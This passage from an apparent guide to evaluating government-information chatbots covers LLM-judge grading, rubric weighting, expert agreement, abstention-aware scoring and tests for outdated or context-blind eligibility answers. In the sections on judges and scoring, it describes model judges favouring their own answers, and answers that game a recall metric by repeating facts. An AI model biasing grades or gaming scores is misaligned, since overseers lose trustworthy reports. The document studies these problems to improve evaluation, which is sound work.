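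| Every fact except the household rule, with the £20,000 limit stated twice in different words | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Leaving out the household rule could lead the woman to claim money she isn't owed, yet it lowers the score only to 0.89. An answer that includes the rule and adds two true details scores lower. If the reference answer had twelve facts, the same omission would lower the score only to 0.96.

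The last row shows a flaw in the recall formula. It counts supported claims, not the different facts they cover, so an assistant can offset a missing fact by repeating another one. Testers can prevent this by having the judge name the fact that supports each claim, then counting how many different facts the answer covers. They can also mark the facts that decide the case and fail any answer that omits one.

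A claim marked "unsupported" can still be true. Majithia and colleagues compared answers with a short reference answer instead of the whole GOV.UK page, so that the judge would not have to work out which of the page's conditions applied. A correct detail that appears only elsewhere on the page therefore counts against the assistant.

### How CitizenQuery-UK scored the models

Majithia and colleagues tested eleven models without giving them documents. Seven answered 7,355 questions, and the four ChatGPT models answered 500. When the models had no example answers to imitate, their mean F1@K ranged from about 0.75 to 0.87. The table gives five of the results.

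| Model | Mean F1@K | Standard deviation | Abstention | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

Scores varied widely around the means. ChatGPT o3 had a median of 0.96, so at least half of its answers scored very well, but its standard deviation of 0.33 means that some must have scored very badly. A model that scored 1 on 81% of questions and 0 on the rest would have a standard deviation of 0.39, which is not much higher. Someone who asks o3 a question is therefore likely to get either a very good answer or a very poor one, at least by this measure.

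Even the low abstention rates in the table may be overstated, because the software that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about 0.7% of valid answers as abstentions. Only Kimi K2's abstention rate was clearly higher than that.

All the models wrote much more than the reference answers contained. When the researchers gave them three example answers, six models made fewer extra claims, but five of those six also scored lower. Shortening an answer can evidently remove useful facts along with the padding.

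The long answers also make the high scores hard to believe. To average 0.87, Claude 4.5 Haiku needed an average precision of at least 77%, even with perfect recall. The reference answers average 499 characters, or about 80 words, enough for perhaps a dozen facts. An answer with 17 more claims than that would have 29. If each fact supported one claim, at most 12 of the 29 could be supported, and F1@K could not exceed 0.59.

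The judge probably accepted many claims that the reference answers did not support. One fact can support several claims, which would explain part of the gap, but the researchers found few overlapping items when they checked how the model had split the answers. They report "strong alignment" between the judge and human graders, but they give no agreement rate for this step, and they checked only 100 outputs across the whole process.

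The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model that the researchers chose because it was fast and easy to access. It also split the answers into claims and was one of the eleven models under test. It came third, behind the larger Llama 3.3 70B in second place and ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and every version of ChatGPT. The researchers warn that the judge may have favoured its own answers. Any favouritism did not keep it near the top in the run with examples, where it fell to eighth place. Still, differences of a few hundredths between these scores are not a reliable basis for choosing a model.

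### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric lets an expert specify what matters in each answer. For the woman's question, a benefits adviser might require the answer to give the £20,000 limit, explain that it covers the whole household, and ask whether she lives with anyone.

Vals AI grades its SNAP questions this way, using criteria validated by policy experts, about seven per question. A model's score is the share of all criteria that it passes, which can make the model look more reliable than it is. If a model passed each criterion 75% of the time, independently of the others, only about 13% of its answers would meet all seven (0.75⁷). In practice, passes probably cluster in the same answers, so the share would be higher, but a 75% score still doesn't mean that three-quarters of answers are safe to act on.

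One published example is a question about how long leftover benefits stay on a Missouri resident's payment card after eligibility ends. The notes for a good answer include Missouri's rule that benefits expire 274 days after the state issues them, even if the person keeps using the card, and a warning that large balances are at risk of theft. The model's answer said that federal law lets states choose between two rules and that the model could not confirm which one Missouri uses. It advised spending the money by the earlier date. The answer passed three of five criteria. Vals AI doesn't show which two it failed, but every criterion counts equally, so the warning about theft affects the score as much as the state's actual rule.

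Weights can correct this. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 criteria, weights each criterion and includes negative criteria, which deduct points from answers that meet them (Pombal, Rei and Martins, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). The adviser could add a negative criterion for telling the woman that she qualifies before asking about her household. For a condition that decides the case, a rule that fails any answer omitting it is safer than a weight, because the assistant cannot make up the points elsewhere.

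Rubrics can miss errors that nobody anticipated. An answer could meet every criterion and still tell the woman to send in the invented form HG2. Checking each claim would catch that error, so a team that has the resources should use both methods.

### When experts disagree

Experts can grade the same answer differently. Suppose the assistant tells the woman, "You may qualify, depending on your household's circumstances." One adviser might pass this because it is true and cautious, while another might fail it because it does not mention combined income or ask who lives with her.

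A team can check its grading by having two experts grade the same answers separately. Raw agreement can overstate how consistently they grade if most answers pass. If each expert passes 80 of 100 answers, they will agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the experts agree on 86 answers, kappa is (0.86 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.56.

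Many disagreements come from vague criteria. Experts are less likely to disagree about whether an answer "states that the limit applies to the household's combined income" than about whether it "explains the income rule". Where they still disagree, a third expert can decide, but the team should keep the original grades. If both experts pass 78 of 100 answers and disagree about eight others, the assistant's accuracy is 78% counting only the answers both passed, and 86% counting those that either passed. Readers can't see this range if the launch report gives only the third expert's total.

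Disagreement among experts also limits how well anyone can check a model judge. If experts agree with each other on 86% of answers, a judge that agrees with one of them on 85% does about as well as another expert would. Vals AI does not publish how often its experts agreed with each other, so it is unclear how many of its judge's apparent mistakes are differences of opinion.

### Correcting a model judge's score

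Vals AI checked its judge against experts, which many testers never do. It compared four candidate models' grades with the experts' grades on 20 answers and chose Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which agreed with the experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria.

| | Expert passed it | Expert failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 67 | 7 |
| Judge failed it | 15 | 33 |

All four judges' counts add up to 122, not 124, and Vals AI doesn't explain the missing two. The choice of judge made little difference, since the worst agreed with the experts on only two fewer criteria than the best. The 80.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the experts about 67% of the time (82 of 122). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.7.

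The judge made more than twice as many false fails as false passes, so its scores are probably too low for a good assistant. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 to correct this kind of error. The formula's original purpose was to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It needs two rates:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true passes that the judge passes. Here it is 67 ÷ 82, or 81.7%.
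- **Specificity** is the share of true fails that the judge fails. Here it is 33 ÷ 40, or 82.5%.

The judged score combines true passes that the judge recognises and true fails that it lets through:

judged score = true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true score gives:

true score = (judged score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a judged score of 70%, the estimated true score is (0.70 + 0.825 − 1) ÷ (0.817 + 0.825 − 1), or about 82%. As a check, if 82 of 100 criteria are true passes, the judge passes 67 of those and 3 of the 18 true fails, for a total of 70.

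Vals AI does not publish corrected scores, and the 82% is a separate calculation based on its counts. It shows how much a judge can affect a score, but it is too uncertain to replace the published score. Lee and colleagues' formula for uncertainty gives a range of about 71% to 95% for the true score. That range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 122 grades as independent when they came from only 20 answers. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a less accurate judge and a lower score, narrowing the range to 10 percentage points takes about 200 expert-graded answers.

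The correction can also go the other way. With these rates, the judge would give an assistant with a true score of 30% about 37%, and one with a true score of 90% about 75%. It therefore makes assistants look more alike than they are. A perfect assistant would score only 82%, so the benchmark's leading score of 77% would be 5 points below the expected maximum.

For a launch decision, the seven false passes may matter more than the average. The judge missed about one in six of the failures that experts found. Correcting the total cannot show which answers those were, so if one of them told a landlord that he could lock out a tenant, it would still count as a success. Specialists should read every test answer on the topics where an error could do the most harm.

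### Judges that treat models differently

The calculation above also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model. All 20 answers in Vals AI's check came from OpenAI's GPT 5.5. The judge might be stricter with a model that writes long answers, or more lenient with one that sounds confident.

Grading errors can reverse a comparison between two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two LLM judges grade biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen because the judge was poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened Qwen's apparent lead to 33 points. The other judge also put Qwen ahead.

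A safer approach is for experts to grade a sample of each model's own answers. One method Fiedler tested starts from the experts' score on that sample and adjusts it using the judge. Suppose experts pass 80% of 200 answers, while the judge passes 70% of the same 200 and 72% of the full test. The full test seems slightly easier than the sample, so the estimate rises by part of that 2-point difference, perhaps to 81%. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less reliable. In the biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 14 points, was too high.

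Fiedler's judges did unusually badly in biology, and a strong judge with a good rubric should do better. But the problem matters whenever developers replace the model behind an assistant. If the judge gives higher marks to the new model's style, the assistant's score will rise even if its accuracy doesn't. Experts need to grade a new sample after the change, since the old error rates may no longer apply.

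Models used as graders often favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with authorship hidden. They compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the other models' rankings of that same answer, so differences in answer quality could not explain the gap. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. This happened with or without a rubric.

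Precise criteria do not always stop a model from favouring its own answers when it grades. Pombal and colleagues used programming tasks in which software can check whether an answer meets each criterion. When an answer failed a criterion, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass its own answer as an unrelated model's. GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall, so these mistakes were rare, but they mostly benefited GPT-5. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, favouritism shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication more than those about accuracy.

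Judges can favour related models as well as themselves. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favoured models from the same developer, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research showing that they also prefer models that work similarly to themselves. This makes the results of the SNAP benchmark harder to interpret, because its judge is a Claude model and Claude models hold four of the top five places. The Claude models may be the best, and neither of the Claude judges that Pombal and colleagues tested on HealthBench favoured its own answers. Vals AI could settle the question by having experts grade some of Claude's answers and comparing the judge's error rates on those answers with its error rates on GPT 5.5's.

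GOV.UK Chat also used a Claude model to write its answers in the October 2025 pilot. DSIT does not say which model judged them, but the human reviewers' grades reduce the risk. A team without enough human graders can choose a judge from a different developer, or use the majority vote of judges from several developers. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five judges was less biased than its individual members, although some bias remained.

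### Scoring that does not reward guessing

Even with a perfect grader, a test encourages hallucination if it gives no credit for abstaining. When a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

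The paper proposes choosing a confidence threshold, t, above which the model should answer. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

The penalty works because a model gains from answering, on average, only if its chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, answering loses a point on average if the model is 80% likely to be right (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1) and gains half a point if it is 95% likely to be right (0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5).

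An example in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the paper, shows how much the scoring matters. It compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The table gives their results per 100 questions, followed by their scores with different penalties.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
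| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | −4 | −51 |
| Score at t = 0.9 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The negative scores mean that if wrong answers did that much harm, people would be better off with an assistant that never answered. An assistant that gets exactly 90% of its answers right scores zero at t = 0.9, however often it abstains.

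The right confidence threshold, t, depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls it impractical to match the penalty to real harm in a general benchmark, because harm varies with the use and the users. A launch team knows both, so it might choose t = 0.5 for a question about a helpline's opening hours and t = 0.99, a penalty of 99 points, for one about whether a landlord may lock out a tenant. It should also deduct something for abstaining if users have nowhere else to get help. Partial answers need their own score, since a 9-point penalty would be far too harsh for an otherwise correct answer that leaves out a telephone number.

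Scoring also affects which improvements developers keep. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the answers were inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

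Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that the model can determine when to guess and when to abstain. For an information assistant, developers could put the confidence threshold for answering in its standing instructions and test the assistant with those same instructions. This helps only if the model can estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be wrong.

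Graders should not count vague caution as abstaining. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but hedging was a poor guide to which answers were guesses. When models answered questions that lacked essential context, only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

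The most useful reply to the woman with the £19,000 pension may be the question "Do you live with anyone who has an income?" Right-or-wrong grading counts this as a failure to answer, and claim-by-claim grading gives it no credit because it contains no claims. Testers who want the assistant to ask such questions need either a criterion that rewards asking or a way to supply the missing fact and grade the assistant's next reply.

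## Whether answers keep up with changes in policy

A grade shows whether an answer was right on the day of the test. Rules on benefits, taxes and fees change, so an assistant that answered every question correctly in March can mislead people in April by giving the same answers. Policy currency is whether an answer states the rule in force when the assistant gives it.

On 1 February 2026 the fee for registering a company in the UK rose to £100 online and £124 by post. *How we’re preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, a post from the UK's Department for Business and Trade (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026), describes a Google search for the cost of setting up a charity. The AI-written summary above the results gave £13 online and £40 by post. According to SME Web's *Companies House to double incorporation fee from £50 to £100*, the online fee had been £50 just before the rise and £12 before May 2024,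 so the £13 figure probably dated from even earlier. The official guidance on fees was correct, but the software had used a different, unmaintained GOV.UK page that mentioned the word "charity".

### Four causes of an outdated answer

If the heating-grant assistant still gives the old £18,000 limit in May, developers can find the fault by checking each copy of the rule in order, from the law to the assistant's answer.

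| Cause | What has happened | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The official page is out of date | The limit rose, but no editor changed the page. | A specialist compares the page with the law, or asks the team that runs the grant. |
| The index is out of date | The page says £20,000, but the assistant's copy of it says £18,000. | Software compares the indexed text with the live page. |
| Old and new pages compete | The search returns the current page along with last year's press release. | Developers read the retrieved passages, remove the old page from a test copy and ask again. |
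| The model's training predates the change | The model receives the right page but gives the limit it learned in training. | Developers skip the search, supply only the current passage and check whether the answer still says £18,000. |

A groundedness check can catch only the last of these, because in the other cases a retrieved passage does contain the £18,000 figure. The remedies also differ, since a newer model will not correct a page that an editor forgot to update and a faster index will not remove a press release.

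Causes can combine, as they did with the company fee, where an outdated official page was available alongside a current one. Press releases are a particular problem because editors are not supposed to update them. Di Tunno says in a reply below the post that chatbots take specific figures from press releases, particularly when the main guidance has changed since the release came out.

Outdated answers can refer people to services that have closed, as well as give old figures. When Which? asked about tracing a lost pension, ChatGPT directed it to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Sometimes only part of an answer is out of date. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes a chatbot that gave the thresholds for declaring political donations as £7,500 to a party and £1,500 to a candidate. The candidate threshold was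 still right, but the party threshold had risen to £11,180 in November 2023.

### A change test, step by step

A change test checks whether the whole system, from the editor's update to the final answer, keeps up with a new rule. In March the heating-grant team sets up a test copy of the assistant and its documents, then writes questions to ask before and after the change. Suppose the grant office applies the limit in force on the day of the claim.

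| Question | Right answer on 31 March | Right answer on 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| What is the income limit? | £18,000, rising to £20,000 tomorrow | £20,000 |
| I'm 70, live alone and have £19,000 a year. Can I get the grant? | Not today, but you can from tomorrow | Yes |
| I claimed on 10 March with £19,000. Was I entitled to it? | No | No, but you can claim again now |
| How old do I have to be? | Over 65 | Over 65 |
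| What is the limit in the neighbouring region? | £16,000 | £16,000 |

The answers about age and the neighbouring region should stay the same. If they change, the update has broken something else.

1. **Ask before the change.** With the old page in place, software asks each question several times a day for a week. This confirms that the assistant gives £18,000 and shows how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.
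2. **Publish the new limit.** An editor changes the page in the test copy, and the team notes the time. The editor should use the same publishing software as for real pages, because pasting the text straight into the index would skip a step that may cause delay.
3. **Measure the delay.** Software repeats the questions every few minutes. The team records when the new text enters the index and when the assistant last gives the old limit.
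4. **Ask about March.** The team asks about the claim of 10 March, for which £18,000 is still the right limit.

An assistant may give both old and new answers for a while after a policy changes, so the date of its last wrong answer measures the delay in updating better than the date of its first right one. If an old page still causes one wrong answer in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error. Asking 20 times gives an 88% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰).

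If a team deletes every mention of the old £18,000 limit, the assistant will answer new claimants correctly, but it may tell someone appealing against a March decision that the limit was £20,000. The question about March often exposes this error. The safest page gives both limits with their dates. Testers also have to set the date in the test copy, because the model gets the current date only from its instructions.

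Rules announced in advance cause the opposite error: the assistant gives the new rule too early. ICAEW's *Significant hikes to Companies House fees in 2026* (2025) reported the new company fees on 26 November, more than nine weeks before they took effect. During that time the online fee was still £50, but the newest articles gave it as £100. An assistant that always preferred the most recent page would have given the wrong fee until February.

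An answer can state the current rule correctly and still mislead the user. Companies House, the UK's company register, closed its registration system from the evening of Friday 30 January until the morning of Monday 2 February, according to SME Web. On the Saturday the online fee was officially £50, but by the time anyone could register online again it had risen to £100. A good answer that weekend would have given the £100 fee, since that is what the user would have to pay.

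The team should decide in advance how long a delay it will accept. An hour may be fine for a change to a helpline's opening times. For a change that affects thousands of claims, the team can have the assistant link to the page instead of answering, from the morning of the change until the new answers pass testing.

### Altered-document tests

Before a rule changes, what the model learned in training usually matches the official page, so developers can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used. They can find out with an altered-document test. They change the heating-grant limit in a test passage to a figure found in no real source, such as £20,640, then give the model the passage and ask for the limit. If it answers £20,640, it followed the passage, but an answer of £18,000 or £20,000 probably came from training.

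The altered figure should be plausible. A model may be right to treat a limit of £2 million as a typing error, so its answer would reveal little about how it handles an ordinary change. Developers should also alter other kinds of fact, such as the minimum age or the name of a form. Rules that stood for years and appear on thousands of websites make the hardest tests, because the old version will have appeared many times in the model's training data.

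The small models that repeated planted errors in Setiawan's experiment would have passed this test, although other tests count the same behaviour as a failure. Passing is still the right result for an assistant that uses only official pages, but it means developers must also check those pages.

The quality of an assistant's answers can depend heavily on what its search retrieves. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models claims to check, along with summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The best setup scored 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The summaries probably covered many of the same claims, which made the task much easier than finding the right page on a government website.

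### What GOV.UK Chat's index guarantees

GOV.UK Chat updates its index whenever an editor publishes or changes a page, which is good protection against it going out of date. According to DSIT, GOV.UK's publishing software sends each new version to the index through a message queue. DSIT does not say how long this usually takes. A team that relies on a queue should still compare the index with the live site from time to time, in case a message fails to arrive.

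The queue carries only what editors publish. If an editor updates the heating grant's main page but forgets a leaflet for carers that repeats the old limit, the index will hold both the new limit and the old one. The search can then return the leaflet, particularly if the question mentions caring.

An old figure can also remain outside the index. DSIT describes Chat's output as coming from GOV.UK content and "previous question and answer examples". If one of those examples contained the £18,000 limit, updating the index would not correct the example. The system also instructs the model to ignore its training data, but no model can do this completely, since it learned to read and write from that data. An altered-document test would measure how well the instruction works for facts.

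### Keeping official pages current

In response to the company-fee error, the Department for Business and Trade searched for other neglected pages, meaning those with no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. It found 150 among the 700,000 or more pages on GOV.UK. Errors on these pages did little harm when hardly anyone found them, but chatbots search for narrow matches to a question and may use a page that no person has opened for years.

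The department redirected the pages, some of them to copies in the National Archives. It didn't leave them up with a banner marking them as withdrawn because people in its user research had skipped such banners. One reader of the post asked whether chatbots would find the archived copies. That risk applies mainly to chatbots that search the whole web. For an assistant that uses only GOV.UK, testers should confirm that a redirected page also leaves the index.

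For pages that stay up, the department is testing a plan to review each one at least every six months and display the date of the next review. Every participant in its research so far said this notice made them more likely to use and trust the page. That trust makes a missed change more harmful, because a page reviewed in March can go out of date on 1 April and still display the notice until September. The plan also calls for updating pages whenever regulations change, which matters more than the six-month interval.

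Di Tunno and Starr's department has tried a simple version of a change test on outside chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot had incorrectly said that any holiday home being let out must have an energy rating of E or higher. After the department published a new page about this, Copilot said that the requirement depended on several factors. The page may well have caused the improvement, but Microsoft could have changed Copilot in the meantime. Asking Copilot about a similar rule without a new page would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

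### How often general chatbots are out of date

Most of the evidence on outdated answers comes from general chatbots, which search the whole web and so retrieve more old pages than an official assistant does. In Vals AI's SNAP tests, models averaged about 52% on questions about citizenship and immigration status, where a 2025 federal law known as HR1 had changed the rules, compared with 58% overall, though there were only six such questions. Exceptions to SNAP's work requirements, which the same law changed, ranked in the upper half of topics, perhaps because people had discussed them much more online. Testers should therefore include obscure changes, since an assistant may do well on a well-known change because its model's training data covered it.

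Outdated information about voting can keep someone from voting. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study that put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated information about one time in ten and Claude about one time in three, though OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Both chatbots had access to the same official information, so a gap that large would have to come mainly from how each one searches and writes.

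Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots' answers stay the same over time by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, Full Fact reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, but sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change to a policy or figure. In a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

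Asking each question only once before and once after a policy change can give a misleading result, because an assistant's answers may vary from day to day. If an assistant gives the old limit on 31 March and the new one when it takes effect on 1 April, its answers may have caught up with the change, or they may be switching between the two limits. Asking daily for a week or two after the change would show which.

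### Reference answers expire too

A test set can go out of date, just as an assistant can. Suppose a team wrote 400 reference answers in March, and 20 of the rules changed on 1 April. In May the team tests an assistant that gives the current answer to 90% of the questions, including 18 of the 20 on changed rules. Those 18 count as wrong against the old reference answers, so the assistant scores 85.5%. A second assistant that still gives its March answers, which were 90% accurate at the time, would score 90%, and the team would choose it even though it is now the worse of the two.

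Majithia and colleagues acknowledge this problem in CitizenQuery-UK. They expected its reference answers to be outdated "almost immediately after release" and plan to publish periodic updates. A launch team cannot wait for periodic updates, so each reference answer needs a record like this one.

| Field | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the income limit for the heating grant? | The same |
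| Reference answer | £18,000 | £20,000 |
| Applies to claims made | Up to 31 March | From 1 April |
| Source | The grant's page, as it stood in March | The grant's page, as updated on 1 April |
| Owner | A named benefits specialist | The same specialist |
| Next review | None | When the page changes, or on 1 October if it has not |

The message that updates the index can also start the review. When an editor changes the grant's page, software can flag every reference answer that cites it, and the owner then confirms or rewrites each one. The team leaves flagged questions out of the score until then. Most edits only fix links or punctuation, so the software should raise an urgent flag only when the passage that supports the answer has changed.

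This will not catch a page that nobody updated when the policy changed. If the assistant and the reference answer both rely on that page, the assistant gets full marks for giving an outdated rule. Owners also need a calendar of dates when policies are likely to change, such as the start of the tax year, and a contact in the team responsible for each policy.

Even the answer to who runs a service can go out of date within months. The Department for Business and Trade published its post on AI misinformation in April 2026, but by August GDS (2026) was working with a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Such reorganisations can also leave reference answers without an owner. Some of the 150 neglected pages had no owner because a predecessor department had published them and never handed them over.

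The team should keep the old entry when it adds a new one. Testers need the old entry for questions about March claims and to see whether a wrong answer matches an earlier rule. A match suggests that the assistant used an outdated source. A figure that was never the limit suggests that the model invented it or that the search found the wrong region's page.

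## Whether eligibility answers take account of the person's circumstances

An answer can state the current rule and still be wrong for the person who asked. This happens most easily with answers about eligibility for a benefit, service or status, because one fact the person did not mention can reverse the answer.

The Times reported one example in May 2026, an answer from GOV.UK Chat about tax-free childcare. The scheme is a government top-up worth up to £2,000 a year per child, or £4,000 for a disabled child, according to HMRC's *tax-free childcare* page. According to Bearing & Course Advisory, Chat told someone whose income was about to rise from £99,000 to £100,000 that they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

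There is an income limit, and the person was about to reach it. Parents lose the top-up if they expect an adjusted net income of over £100,000, which is roughly their taxable income minus pension contributions and gifts to charity. Someone on exactly £100,000 still qualifies, so Chat's "yes" may have been right. But £50 of savings interest would make it wrong, and a pension contribution could make it right again. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) lists the answer among reported examples of incorrect guidance, while the government maintains that Chat responded appropriately. A yes-or-no test would not settle the dispute, because it would pass the "yes" without checking the reason. A good answer would have given the £100,000 limit, warned that the rise would leave no room for other income, asked whether the person had any, and mentioned that the same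 limit applies to a partner's income.

In the other case, a pensioner with £33,000 asked about repaying a heating payment, and Chat began its answer with a flat "No". But by "my pension" the person might have meant only a workplace pension, and a full State Pension on top of that would take them far over the £35,000 threshold. Chat should have started by stating the threshold and asking whether £33,000 was the person's whole taxable income.

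GDS designed Chat to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. These two requests were clear, but each left out a fact that the rule depends on, and an assistant can notice the omission only by comparing the question with the rule. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group sensibly advises users to give Chat as much information as possible, but people who do not know the rule cannot tell which information matters. Some of the questions that the government advertises also leave out nearly all the facts needed to answer them. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* gives the example "What free childcare am I entitled to?", which nobody could answer without knowing the child's age and the parents' work and income.

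### Cases around a limit

Testers can check whether an assistant applies a limit correctly by asking about people just below it, exactly at it and just above it. For tax-free childcare, they could use adjusted net incomes of £99,999, £100,000 and £100,001, where the correct answers are yes, yes and no. The middle case matters because different rules use "over", "at least" or "up to", and a model can easily swap one for another when it summarises a page.

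Such cases are realistic because people do arrange their affairs around limits. The research centre CenTax has estimated that nearly 12,000 parents could be deliberately keeping their income below £100,000 (Alencar, 2026, *Number of parents at edge of £100k tax trap to 'grow dramatically'*). These parents are also among the most likely to ask about the limit.

Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* gives an example from SNAP of two similar rules with different age limits. The general work requirements stop at age 60, but a separate time limit for adults without dependants now applies through age 64, so a 62-year-old is exempt from the first and may be subject to the second. Testers would need to ask about people aged 59, 62 and 65 to find out whether an assistant confuses the two rules. In Ponak's pilot of 30 questions, small models that are now old generally did well on basic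 thresholds but struggled with layered cases like this one.

Writing these cases can also reveal unclear guidance. If the heating grant is for people "over 65", two specialists may disagree about whether someone who turned 65 in March qualifies. If they do, the grant office needs to reword its page before anyone can fairly test the assistant on it.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

The two cases in a pair differ only in one fact, which changes the answer. Propel wrote a pair about the SNAP eligibility of someone who lost their job two months ago and has $10,000 in the bank. The expected answer is no in Texas, where all applicants face a limit on savings, and yes in California, where most do not.

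The results show why the test needs both halves. OpenAI's o3 Mini and GPT-4o Mini gave the right answer for Texas, but every OpenAI model that Propel tested got California wrong or refused to answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed California but failed Texas. One right answer out of two looks like partial knowledge, but none of these three models correctly told the two states apart. All three are old, and a newer model would probably do better on such a well-known difference.

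*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) has a suitable set of questions, covering 50 US government benefits, each with one person who qualifies and one who does not. Testers should count a pair as correct only if both answers are, because a model that said yes to everybody would score 50% on the single questions but zero on the pairs. The questions supply every relevant fact, however, so they test only whether a model can apply a rule, not whether it would notice missing information.

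### Facts the person leaves out

When a person leaves out a deciding fact, the assistant can ask for it or answer for each possibility. The test question in Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* does not mention a state: "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" Propel asked 44 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI this question in August and September 2025.

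GPT-3.5's answer that $10,000 "may make you ineligible" would discourage people from applying even in the many states with no general savings limit. Models from mid-2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave vague answers that mentioned that some states had dropped the limit but sometimes included outdated federal figures. The best models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gave answers explaining that whether the person qualified depended on the state, and listed the 13 states that still had limits. Some also gave Nebraska's limit as $25,000, so a person with $10,000 could qualify even there.

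This is good evidence of progress on one question, but it shows little about less familiar rules. Propel also used Claude Opus 4.1 to help analyse the answers, and that model was among the best performers. The conditional answer works well for users because they know which state they live in. It would work less well if it depended on a fact that people often misjudge, such as their adjusted net income.

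An assistant can also say "it depends" without knowing what it depends on. In its earlier tests, Propel asked when a SNAP recipient who has just been hired should report the new income. OpenAI's o1 and two Gemini models correctly chose "it depends" from the options. Propel then added that the person lived in California and that their income reporting threshold was marked "N/A", which meant they could wait until their next report or renewal. Only o1 answered correctly. A tester who had asked only the vague version would have concluded that the Gemini models understood a rule they could not apply. Every question whose expected answer is "it depends" therefore needs a second version that supplies the missing facts.

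Some tests require the model to obtain facts about the person itself. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduced BeNYfits, a benchmark in which a model receives the rules of a benefit and questions a simulated user until it judges that it has enough information to give a verdict. It should reach the right verdict in as few turns as possible. For example, one programme requires applicants to be out of work and to have been homeless, in foster care or in a household that receives SNAP. Once the user says that they were in foster care, the model should not ask about SNAP, since the answer could not change the result.

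Counting turns is useful because an assistant could otherwise pass by asking everyone a long list of questions, and people on a phone may give up after the fourth. But avoiding a wrong eligibility answer matters much more than saving a turn, so testers should report accuracy and the number of turns separately.

### A small set for the heating grant

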